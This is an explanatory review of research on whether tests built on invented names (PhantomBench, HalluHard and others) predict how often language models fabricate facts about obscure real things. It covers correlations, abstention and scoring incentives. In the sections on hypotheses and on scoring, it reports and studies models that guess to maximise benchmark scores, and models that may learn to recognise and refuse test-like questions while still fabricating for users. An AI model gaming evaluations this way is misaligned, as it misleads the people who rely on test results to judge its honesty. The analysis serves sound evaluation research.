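# Whether tests with invented names predict what language models fabricate for real users

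## What an invented-name test measures and what it is meant to predict

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false details as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Fabrication is a narrower term for stating specific information as fact without any basis, such as a model giving the year of a battle not covered in its training data. To test how readily a model fabricates, researchers often ask it about an invented person, work, species, product or term. Such a question is a fictitious-entity probe, and the right response is to say that the thing is unknown or does not exist.

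Jung and Gonen (2026) asked several models where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, as part of *PHANTOMBENCH*, a collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and names. No such crash is on record; the name combines fragments of real names. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, fabricated an answer, placing the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and giving the disaster a second name. Qwen 3 8B, from Alibaba, abstained, replying that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name. Abstaining means declining to give the requested information because of doubt or lack of knowledge, in whatever words. A model can abstain by expressing uncertainty, pointing out a problem in the question, asking for context, or answering a corrected question instead. Qwen also mentioned a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta. That claim is doubtful,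 but a scorer who checks only whether the model abstained would still pass the reply.

The usual score is the false acceptance rate, which is the share of probes that the model answers as if the invented thing existed, so a lower rate is better. The term comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025).

The test is popular because it is easy to mark. Any information about a non-existent thing is wrong by definition, so the scorer needs no answer key and only has to decide whether the model treated the thing as real. Another language model can do this, and the one that Bang and colleagues used agreed with human readers about 95% of the time. New names are also easy to make. Bang and colleagues swap words between real species names and check the result against a taxonomic database, which gives names such as "Penapis lusitanica". They can make new names for every run, so developers cannot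 simply train on the test items.

Checking facts about an obscure real entity, one that rarely appears in training data, is much slower. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students checked some 120 claims from ten model answers about research papers, which took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. Many rare and specialised subjects have no reference source that would allow such checking at scale.

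Hardly anyone asks a chatbot about an invented species, so the score matters to users only if it predicts how the same model responds when they ask about real but little-known things.

### Four things a score might predict

Suppose four imaginary models take two tests, one made of probes and one made of questions about obscure real entities.

| Model | Probes answered as if real | Obscure real questions answered wrongly |
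|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% |
| B | 15% | 35% |
| C | 40% | 45% |
| D | 70% | 60% |

The probes rank all four models correctly, so a buyer could use them to choose between the models. But they badly underestimate how often model A fabricates, which is 5% of the time on probes and 30% on real questions. The rate measured by probes also depends on the kind of name. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 66% of the scrambled species and medicine names that Bang and colleagues tried, but only 19% of their invented businesses, events and products.

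Suppose the developer of model D trains it to reject invented names. Its false acceptance rate drops from 70% to 5%, but its wrong answers on real questions only drop from 60% to 58%, so users benefit very little. The table could not be used to predict this because it compares finished models and doesn't show the effect of changing one of them.

A user may also want to know whether a particular answer is false. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 real questions, and 30 of those answers are wrong. Its probe score is a single number for the whole model, so it cannot identify the 30 wrong answers. Identifying them requires a signal that varies between answers, such as the model's confidence in each one.

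"Predict" can therefore mean predicting how much a model fabricates, how models rank against each other, what effect a training change has, or whether a single answer is true. Evidence that a test predicts one of these does not show that it predicts the others.

For ranking, the standard measure is rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two tests agree on the order of the same models. Kendall's version, called tau, compares the models in pairs. Four models make six pairs, and a pair counts as an agreement if the same model does worse on both tests. In the table, the tests agree on all six pairs, which gives a tau of 1. If B and C changed places on the real questions, the tests would agree on five pairs and disagree on one, giving (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67. A fully reversed order gives -1, and a value near 0 means the tests agree about as often as they disagree. Small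 samples can mislead, because four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

Bang and colleagues compared 13 models on their two sets of invented names and found a tau of 0.59. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so the two sets ranked 62 pairs in the same order and 16, about a fifth, in the opposite order. Both sets were built for the same purpose and consist entirely of things that do not exist, so it would be odd to demand much closer agreement between probes and real questions.

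### Willingness to answer and knowledge

Wrong answers on any test come from two quantities multiplied together, an identity that Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, sets out for models that may decline a question:

*share of wrong answers = share answered × share wrong among those answered*

GPT-4o was given a closed-book test of short questions drawn from Wikipedia, meaning that it had to answer from memory, without web search or supplied documents. It declined about 4% of the questions and answered the other 96%. Of those answers, 45% were wrong, so it answered about 43% of all the questions wrongly (0.96 × 0.45 ≈ 0.43).

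Every answer to a question about an invented name is wrong, so the false acceptance rate equals the share of questions the model answers. The test therefore measures how willing a model is to answer and provides no information about what the model knows.

On real questions, how much a model knows and how willing it is to answer when it doesn't know vary separately. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark about real entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct account of 38.8% of the entities, so by that measure they know equally much. Yet Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained on most of the rest and Gemma almost never did. Willingness to answer explains nearly all of this difference, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on invented-name tests. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial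 Analysis, put 6,000 specialist questions to models closed-book. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39%. By the published rates, Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%, because Haiku was readier to say that it did not know.

Abstaining can also be a mistake, however, because a model may decline a question whose answer it could be expected to know. An invented-name test does not measure these false refusals. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 obscure questions, 40 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and its developer then makes it decline 20 more. If it declines them regardless of what it knows (general caution), it is left with about 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If it declines 20 that it would have got wrong (selective abstention), it keeps all 40 right answers and gives only 20 wrong ones. Both versions could have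 the same false acceptance rate. Bang and colleagues found an extreme case of general caution in Google's Gemma models, which gave no information about invented medicines because they gave none about any medicine.

The same trade-off still appears in current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on closed-book factual questions, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

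Papers also define "hallucination rate" differently. If a model answers 40 of 100 real questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30, Şenol would report a rate of 30%, the wrong answers as a share of all questions. Bang and colleagues would divide by the 70 questions answered and get 43%. Jackson and colleagues would divide by the 60 that the model did not get right and get 50%. Jung and Gonen, who work with invented concepts, use the term for the false acceptance rate.

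### How real queries differ from probes

Fan and colleagues ask for the dimensions of "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar and which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte. The two questions look similar, but only Karmakar's work exists. The question about "Surface 6" therefore has a right answer, and a model that abstains leaves the user without information they could have used.

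A model also often knows only part of the facts about a real thing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title that was plausible for a computer scientist who works on machine learning. ChatGPT also gave a year that was off by one. A model can use such partial knowledge to make a convincing guess, and it has less to draw on when the name is invented.

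Probes tend to be short questions about one named thing, while users often want several paragraphs. A long answer contains dozens of separate claims, and a model may be right to answer and still fabricate one of them. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained substantially more often on short questions than in long open-ended replies. In other cases, the user supplies no name at all. One of Fan and colleagues' programming questions, for example, asks for five Scala libraries that perform a certain task. The request contains nothing unfamiliar, so a tendency to decline questions about unfamiliar names would not stop the model from inventing a library.

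Finally, many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which does more to establish that a thing exists than to get its details right. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often keeps a model from failing a probe, probably because the search returns nothing. A search for a rare real term does return some pages, and the model can still misreport them. When Fan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 web search on research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% to 7%, but 30% of claims were still not supported by the source they cited.

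### Two hypotheses

People who expect invented-name tests to predict what models fabricate for real users assume that models have a general habit of answering when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues give the best-known account of where such a habit would come from. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday therefore has a 1-in-365 chance of a point it wouldn't get by admitting ignorance. Developers tune their models to do well on these benchmarks, so the models stay in what Kalai and colleagues call "test-taking" mode. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

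A model with this habit should fill gaps whether a name is invented or merely obscure. The statistics of training also suggest this. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model fresh from its initial training on text should hallucinate at least as often as the share of such facts that appeared only once in that text. An invented name is rarer still, since it appeared zero times. Jung and Gonen accordingly propose invented concepts as a proxy for rare ones.

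The rival hypothesis is that models learn to refuse questions that look like tests. Fan and colleagues suggest how this could happen unintentionally. An invented name has no consistent footprint in the training data, whereas a little-known painter or paper has left a few traces, enough to prompt a guess. A model could then refuse questions about wholly unfamiliar names but still guess about those it has rarely seen. Deliberate training might widen this gap if developers teach refusal with invented names and the model learns to recognise such questions rather than its own lack of knowledge. Bang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law as a general warning that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it.

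The argument about test-taking also supports this rival view, and Fan and colleagues cite it for that purpose. Grading that rewards lucky guesses encourages guessing about real things in particular, because a guess about Kalai's birthday is occasionally right, while a guess about an invented name such as *Penapis lusitanica* never is. It would still do so in a model that had learned to refuse every invented name.

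The two hypotheses predict different results for real questions when probe scores improve. If a general habit causes both kinds of error, models that accept fewer invented names should also give fewer wrong answers about obscure real entities, and training that reduces one kind of error should reduce the other. If models recognise probes, false acceptance can fall close to zero while fabrication about real things stays the same. Both could be true. Different developers' models may vary enough in their general readiness to answer that probes rank them correctly, even though training on invented names changes little except the probe score.

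## PhantomBench: invented concepts compared with rare real ones

In June 2026, Jung and Gonen asked eight models the same types of question about invented, rare and common concepts to test whether they treat invented concepts like rare ones. Abstention rates on invented and rare concepts rose and fell together, and Jung and Gonen concluded that invented concepts are a reliable proxy for rare ones. Their comparison is the most direct evidence that questions about invented entities can stand in for questions about obscure real ones.

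### Making the invented concepts

PhantomBench contains 62,411 invented concepts, which Jung and Gonen made by recombining parts of real names from 17 collections. About 36,900 are terms from medicine, science and law. Their program makes each term by replacing half the words of a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, it blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The other 25,500 or so are entities, mostly events but also places and creative works. The program makes each entity by joining a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner".

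Jung and Gonen then checked each name against Dolma, a public collection of training text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and removed any that appeared there. Some of the remaining names might belong to real things, because Dolma's text stops in 2023 and the search finds only exact matches. But a name that never occurs in so much text is unlikely to be familiar to a model.

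PhantomBench has four types of question about each concept, covering its existence, meaning, date and place. For "Battle for Wagner", a model might have to say whether it is a real event, what it was about, when it happened or where. The last three types are worded as if the concept is real, as users' questions usually are, and this makes them harder. Six small open models answered questions about the whole collection. Their average false acceptance rate, the share of questions answered as if the concept existed, was 16.2% for existence questions and 33.4% for meaning questions. The rate differed even more between models. It was 7.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

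Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply was an abstention. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with four human markers about as well as they agreed with one another.

### Invented, rare and common concepts

For the comparison, Jung and Gonen took 2,260 of the invented concepts and collected similar numbers of rare and common real ones. Rare concepts appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones at least 500 times. The six small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo-7B answered questions about all of them. OLMo-7B was trained on Dolma, so the counts show how often each name appeared in its training data. For the other seven models, the counts are only an estimate.

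Eight models, four question types and two datasets (terms and entities) make 64 settings. Each setting gives a pair of rates, such as the share of date questions that Llama declines for invented terms and the share it declines for rare terms. Jung and Gonen used Pearson's correlation to measure how closely the paired rates are related. Like a rank correlation, it runs from -1 to 1, but it uses the rates themselves instead of their order. The correlation was 0.755 between invented and rare concepts, and only 0.322 between invented and common ones.

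PhantomBench also compares how the models abstain. A model might express uncertainty, ask for context, guess at a meaning from the parts of the name, or avoid the question while treating the concept as real. Most models used a similar mix of these styles on invented and rare concepts. On common concepts, more of the abstentions treated the concept as real, as when a model replies that it has no particular date of origin.

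The similar styles suggest that models decline questions about rare concepts because the names are unfamiliar, as they do with invented ones. But this part of the study covers only questions that the models declined, and most fabrication happens when they answer.

Because of the styles, the low correlation of 0.322 for common concepts may also not rule out general caution as the explanation. A model that is cautious about everything would abstain more on common concepts too, but models seem to decline many questions about these concepts because the question doesn't suit the concept. The question of where an everyday scientific term "was discovered", for instance, may have no sensible answer. Abstention on common concepts is then a poor measure of caution, and it could correlate weakly with the other rates even if caution explained most of the match between invented and rare concepts.

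Jung and Gonen found that many of the models abstained far more on invented concepts than on common ones. But the three that abstained most on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more than the other models on common ones. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that a general tendency to abstain may explain part of these three models' good scores.

### Eight models or 64 data points?

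Each model supplies eight of the 64 pairs, and those eight are not independent. A model that readily declines date questions is likely to decline place questions too. Treating such pairs as independent is an error that Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call inflating the units of analysis. In their example, researchers measure ten people before and after a treatment. With ten data points, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be statistically significant. If the researchers count both measurements of each person, they have 20 data points and the threshold falls to 0.44, although they have still studied only ten people.

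For PhantomBench, the width of the 95% confidence interval around 0.755 depends heavily on how many independent points the 64 settings represent. The interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.84 if all 64 were independent, and from about 0.11 to 0.95 if there were only eight independent points. The true uncertainty lies between these extremes, because settings from the same model are related but not duplicates.

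The difference between the correlations of 0.755 and 0.322 is also less certain than it looks. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against concluding that two correlations differ without testing the difference, and Jung and Gonen report no such test. With eight independent points, the confidence interval around 0.322 would run from about -0.50 to 0.84, which covers most of the interval around 0.755.

One remedy is to resample whole families of related models and see how much the correlation changes. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) do this with 53 models from 31 families in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. It would work less well on eight models from five developers, because *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that even error estimates that allow for such groups are too small when there are few groups.

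### How pooling can create a correlation

Pooling the settings can also produce a high correlation even when the probes rank models wrongly. Suppose two models, E and F, answer two types of question.

| Question type | Model | Abstains on invented concepts | Abstains on rare concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | E | 30% | 40% |
| Meaning | F | 40% | 30% |
| Date | E | 80% | 90% |
| Date | F | 90% | 80% |

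The correlation across the four rows is 0.92. Yet on both types of question, the model that abstains more on invented concepts abstains less on rare ones, so anyone who used the probes to choose between E and F would choose wrongly. The correlation is high only because both models abstain more on date questions than on meaning questions. The type of question also affects real models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 26% of the meaning questions about invented terms as if the terms existed, but only 1% of the date questions.

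A general tendency to decline questions can have the same effect. The four rows could instead describe four different models that were all asked the same type of question, two that rarely decline and two that often do. The 0.92 would then come entirely from the difference between the two pairs. It would be just as high if the models that often decline did so at random, regardless of which questions they could answer correctly.

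Saccenti (2023), *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, uses simulated data to show the problem. Two variables are almost uncorrelated within each of two groups of 100 observations. But one group has higher averages on both variables, so merging the groups gives a correlation of 0.76, which happens to be almost exactly the PhantomBench figure.

Most of the correlation in the actual study probably reflects some models answering more readily than others, rather than differences between question types. Jung and Gonen published the false acceptance rates on these invented concepts for seven of the eight models. Differences between models account for about 81% of the variance in those rates, and differences between question types for only about 8%. This strengthens the case for using probes to rank models, since a ranking depends on differences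 between models, but it also means that the study has closer to eight useful data points than 64.

One of those points, Gemma 3 12B, lies far from the rest. It accepted 71% of the invented concepts on average, while the other six models with published rates averaged between 8% and 35%. Gemma accounts for about two-thirds of the variance between the seven models. Saccenti shows that a single distant point can raise a Pearson correlation from zero to nearly 1. An outlier can still be valid, as Makin and Orban de Xivry note, and Gemma 3 presumably does answer more readily than the other models. But a test that identifies one extreme model may not be able to rank the others, and Jung and Gonen do not report the correlation without Gemma 3.

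More models would help, and Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, advise using at least ten to compare two benchmarks. They found that Kendall's tau between two popular benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models they included. Agreement was also lower among models of similar ability, which a buyer is most likely to choose between.

High correlations across models are also fairly common, even between tests of different things. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Shared methods can also increase agreement between benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used a language model as judge, and that this mattered more than whether they were meant to measure the same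 concept.

Jung and Gonen used the same question types and the same judge for invented and real concepts. The judge was also one of the eight models under test. Their printed instructions for the judge describe the term as non-existent, and they print no separate version for real terms. If the judge received the same instructions for rare real concepts, the instructions gave it a false premise, which could have made its verdicts on the two sets more alike.

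### Declining to answer and answering correctly

The comparison measures how often models decline questions about rare concepts. Jung and Gonen did not check whether the models' answers were true, and an answer about a rare concept may be correct, unlike an answer about an invented one.

*KGHaluBench* also tested three of the eight models, prompting them for short accounts of real entities from the database Wikidata and comparing each account with a reference description. The table shows both studies' results, with each model's PhantomBench rates averaged over the four question types and two datasets.

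| Model | Invented concepts accepted | Real entities: abstained | Real entities: false account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 31% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 3% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 1% | 21% |

Llama abstained most often and Gemini least often in both studies, but the models' order by false accounts differed. Gemini accepted the most invented concepts but gave the fewest false accounts of real entities, because it described about 77% of them correctly, against 39% for each of the other two. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and *KGHaluBench* includes well-known entities, which favour a model with broad knowledge. Even so, the results show how models' ranking by abstention can carry over from invented things to real ones while their ranking by false statements does not.

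Results for a larger Llama model also differ between the two benchmarks. On PhantomBench, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 accepted about 22% of the invented concepts, nearly three times the rate of the 8-billion version. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.3 70B abstained much less often than the small model (6% against 31%) but gave slightly fewer false accounts (25% against 30%). The two studies may have used different releases of the larger model. The likely explanation is that the larger model guesses more often but also knows more, and only the guessing affects its score on invented concepts.

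The conclusion that invented concepts are a reliable proxy for rare ones is therefore best supported for willingness to answer. A model that declines far more questions about invented concepts than another model probably also declines more questions about rare ones, at least when the models differ as much as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. This is limited evidence for ranking models by how often they decline, and it does not establish which model will tell users fewer false things. The study did not test whether training a model to reject invented concepts changes its answers about rare ones, or whether any feature of an individual answer shows that it is false.

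### Levels, larger models and vaguer names

The correlation also cannot be used to estimate how often a model will abstain on rare concepts, because two sets of rates can rise and fall together and still differ widely. Jung and Gonen do not publish the abstention rates on rare concepts, only their correlation with the rates on invented ones, so the size of the gap between the two is unknown.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only commercial model in the comparison. Seven of the eight models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the leading chatbots. Their size matters because behaviour on invented concepts does not change steadily with size. In the Qwen 3 family, the false acceptance rate for questions about where an invented entity is or took place fell from 33% in the smallest model to 16% in the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 43% in the 32-billion-parameter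 model. Jung and Gonen did not include the larger models in the comparison with rare concepts, so it is unclear whether abstention on rare concepts also changes unevenly with size.

People also rated the invented entities as less specific than rare real ones. Two fluent English speakers scored samples of invented and rare concepts on a five-point scale. Invented entities averaged 2.64 for specificity, meaning how precisely a name picks out one thing, while rare real entities averaged 3.62. Some invented names, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", are rather vague. For terms, the ratings showed no significant difference between invented and real ones.

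A vague name might prompt a model to ask what the user means, which counts as an abstention, or it might make a general answer easier to invent. A real but obscure conference usually has a more distinctive name, and a model's training data may include a few details about it that encourage a guess. Vagueness affects entities more than terms, and entities are closer to the people, works and events that users ask about.

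### False claims in replies that abstain

Like Qwen's reply about the invented Delta train crash, other abstentions also contained doubtful claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions from different models and question types by hand. In 23 of them (35.9%), the model declined the question but made specific factual claims about related things. They checked those claims against web sources and found false or invented information in 11 replies (17.2% of the 64).

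The sample is small, and the share of all abstentions that contain a false claim could plausibly be from about 10% to 28%. Even 10% would cast doubt on the low scores in this study. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on about 93% of the questions in the full collection. If 10% of those abstentions contained a false claim, that would be about 9% of its replies, more than its false acceptance rate of 7.3%.

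## HalluHard: the same questions about invented and little-known works

Jung and Gonen found that a model's abstention rates on invented and rare concepts are correlated, but the correlation does not show how far apart the two rates are. In a small experiment near the end of *HalluHard* (February 2026), Fan and colleagues asked models the same questions about invented works and about real but little-known ones. The models fabricated more often about the real ones. This is the most direct evidence against treating a false acceptance rate as an estimate of how often a model will fabricate for users.

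### Matched questions about art and research

The experiment has 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. One group is about invented artworks, and another is about real works by lesser-known artists that local galleries have exhibited. A third is about invented research papers, and a fourth is about real papers with fewer than 50 citations.

Fan and colleagues used the same question templates for real and invented works. Each question about a paper is about its authors, their institution, the year, the journal or the DOI (a code that identifies a publication online). Each question about art is about the artist, the year, the medium, the museum department that houses the work, or its culture or period. One question is about who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", which does not exist. Another is about the DOI of a real paper, with six citations, on people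 who donated blood plasma after having COVID-19. The wording of these two questions doesn't show whether either paper exists.

The remaining three groups cover geography, history and science, and mix invented things with obscure ones. One question asks for the elevation of the invented "Mount Everbriar". Another asks who was the municipal archivist of "Port-Lys" in 1564, a detail Fan and colleagues describe only as extremely obscure or fabricated. The comparison therefore depends on the 200 questions about art and research.

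In both fields, models abstained more often on the invented works and fabricated more often about the niche ones. Fan and colleagues call the gap "pronounced" but do not quantify it in their discussion. The technology news site The Decoder reports in *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* that models hallucinated "far more often" on niche knowledge. The models included versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's V3.2, which are much more capable than the small open models that make up most of those tested in PhantomBench.

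Questions about real works have answers, so a good model should answer more of them, and the difference in abstention would not be worrying by itself. The difference in fabrication is stronger evidence of a problem, because correct answers lower the fabrication rate only for niche works. Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions about invented works, and a quarter of its answers about niche works are correct. It would fabricate more about niche works only if it answered more than about 27% of the niche questions. If models fabricate much more about niche works, they must be answering many more of those questions than their knowledge justifies.

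### Why a few traces might prompt a guess

Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to the traces that niche works leave in the training data. The data may include a little-known paper's title several times but its DOI once or never. The model then recognizes the title well enough to treat the question as answerable, although it never learned the answer. On HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the team calls this a "dangerous middle zone" in which models fill in missing specifics with the most likely details.

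Research papers are a plausible case of this. Models are notorious for fabricating references, although the theory in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) predicts errors mainly on facts that appear only once in training. Kalai and colleagues point out that researchers publicise their work, so a paper is often mentioned on a personal web page, in a CV and in other papers' references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Several mentions could then be enough for a model to recognise a title but not to reproduce the details that go with it.

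The experiment did not test this explanation directly, because Fan and colleagues did not count how often each work appears in any training data or check whether the models recognised the titles. They acknowledge that what counts as niche depends on the model, since developers use different training data and stop collecting it at different dates. Some of the real works may be missing from a model's training data, and to that model they would be no different from invented ones. Such works would make the two groups more alike, so the gap between invented works and real works that do appear in the training data may be larger than the one Fan and colleagues observed.

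Models might also recognize the invented titles by their style. "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", the invented artwork, has a stock literary sound that the real "Surface 6" lacks. A model could decline the question based on this style, without any sense of what it does and doesn't know. Jung and Gonen had people rate how natural and specific their invented names seemed, but Fan and colleagues report no similar check.

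### When guessing pays

For the second part of their explanation, Fan and colleagues use Kalai and colleagues' argument that test scoring gives models an incentive to guess. The strength of that incentive depends on the penalty for errors.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away *L* points for a wrong answer. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

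*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Guessing beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. With a penalty of 1 point, the guess must be more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, more than 75%. The table gives the expected score for a single guess; abstaining scores 0.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
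|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | -0.60 |
| 10% | 0.10 | -0.80 | -2.60 |
| 0% (invented name) | 0 | -1 | -3 |

A model that guesses on 100 questions, with a 10% chance of being right on each, can expect 10 right answers and 90 wrong ones. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it scores 10 points, while a model that abstains on all 100 scores 0. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the guessing model scores -80.

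Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test with no penalty for wrong answers, whatever the model believes. Their proof assumes that some answer other than "I don't know" can earn the point, so at least one answer has a chance of being right and a higher expected score than abstaining. This assumption fails when the question is about an invented work, because no author or date would be correct.

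But a model cannot identify invented works with certainty. Suppose it estimates that a vaguely familiar title has a 50% chance of being real, and it has a 20% chance of guessing the right year if the work is real. The guess then has a 10% chance of being right. For an unfamiliar title with an estimated 1% chance of being real, that falls to 0.2%. Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing raises the expected score in both cases. The incentive argument alone therefore implies that models will guess about invented works too, unless they estimate that the works have no chance of being real.

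A small penalty for false answers would produce the pattern that Fan and colleagues found. If a false answer loses 0.05 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above about 5%. The model would then guess about the vaguely familiar title and decline to answer about the unfamiliar one. Developers discourage false answers to some extent. OpenAI's published guidelines rank no answer above a wrong one, as Kalai and colleagues (2026) note, but do not specify how much worse a wrong answer is. A mild penalty could bring the false acceptance rate close to zero without stopping most guesses about real works.

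### From scoring to behaviour

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show the effect of scoring.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | -4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | -56.2 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy, the usual headline figure, than GPT-5-mini, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5-mini scores far higher.

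Kalai and colleagues then told both models that abstaining would score zero. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and 76.7% incorrectly, much like o4-mini. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions than it had without the instruction. About 9% of these extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. Its earlier abstention had therefore been selective, mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

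The instruction nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's wrong answers without changing the model's knowledge. A company that builds a chatbot on such a model adds its own instructions, which could also change how readily the model answers. A false acceptance rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore poorly predict how much the model fabricates under another.

Scoring can explain how models behave in ordinary use only if it also influences how developers train and choose them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores. Training can also reward guessing directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards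 (2025)* warns that rewarding only correct answers does not discourage guessing and often makes models give more wrong answers on other kinds of problem.

However, models do not follow these incentives precisely. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them the equivalent of 3 or 9 points. All four still guessed so often that they scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. They either overestimated their chances of being right or did not adjust enough to the penalty. The incentive argument is best read as describing what training encourages, and it does not imply that a model calculates the odds before each answer.

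### Limits of the experiment

Fan and colleagues' experiment has 50 questions in each group, so it can detect only large differences for a single model. If a model fabricated on half the questions in one group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 63%. Within one field, the gap between invented and niche works would need to be about 20 percentage points to be unlikely to be due to chance. Testing more models on the same works helps only partly, because niche works that were unusually likely to prompt fabrication would affect every model's results.

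The matched questions also cover only artworks and research papers. Users ask about people, medicines, companies and places too, where the gap may differ. False acceptance rates vary widely with the kind of name, as GPT-4o's did in *HalluLens*, so there is little reason to expect the same gap across subjects.

Many of the questions ask for details that almost nobody remembers, such as a paper's DOI or, in one example question, a painting's dimensions. Even people who know the work well would usually have to look these up. A high fabrication rate on such details does not measure how often a model would misstate the paper's argument or the artist's nationality. Some art templates also fit poorly. For example, a commercial gallery has no museum departments, so asking which department houses a work on sale there may have no right answer, in which case a model would be correct to abstain.

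Some details are also much easier to guess than others. "Oil on canvas" will be right for many paintings, and a recent year for many papers, but a guessed DOI will almost never be right. Results for each template would help test the incentive argument. If models guess because they might be right, they should guess the medium of a niche painting much more readily than the DOI of a niche paper. If they guess both about equally often, the familiarity of the title probably matters more than the odds of being right. Fan and colleagues do not report results by template, or say whether each template appears equally often for invented and niche works. An uneven mix could create part of the gap.

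The experiment includes only short answers, and models abstain much less in long ones. Even the fabrication rate on niche works could therefore be an underestimate for someone who asks for several paragraphs about a little-known painter. The experiment gives good reason to think that tests with invented names underestimate fabrication about little-known works, but its results can't be used to calculate a corrected rate for ordinary use.

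### The same order at different levels

Fan and colleagues' result and the PhantomBench correlation of 0.755 between abstention rates on invented and on rare concepts can both hold, because a correlation stays the same if every rate in one set shifts by the same amount. For example, suppose four models each answer 10% of the questions about niche works correctly.

| Model | Abstains: invented | Abstains: niche | Fabricates: invented | Fabricates: niche |
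|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 95% | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| H | 85% | 45% | 15% | 45% |
| J | 70% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| K | 50% | 15% | 50% | 75% |

The correlation between the two abstention columns is 0.99, and the models rank in the same order on both tests. Yet every model fabricates 25 to 30 percentage points more often about niche works than about invented ones. A buyer who used the probes to choose model G would choose correctly, but an expected fabrication rate of 5% would be much too low for questions about niche works.

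Multiplying the probe score by a fixed number would not correct it, because model G fabricates six times as often about niche works as about invented ones, and model K only one and a half times as often. Adding a fixed number of percentage points would work fairly well in this table, but only because the gap is nearly constant in this example, and neither study establishes that it is for real models.

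The models' ranking by fabrication also holds here because all four know equally little. The ranking can change when models differ in knowledge, as it did in *KGHaluBench*. When the 2026 SimpleQA tests gave no instruction about penalties, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about 33% of questions and Gemini 3 Pro on only about 1%, yet they answered similar shares wrong, about 30% and 28%.

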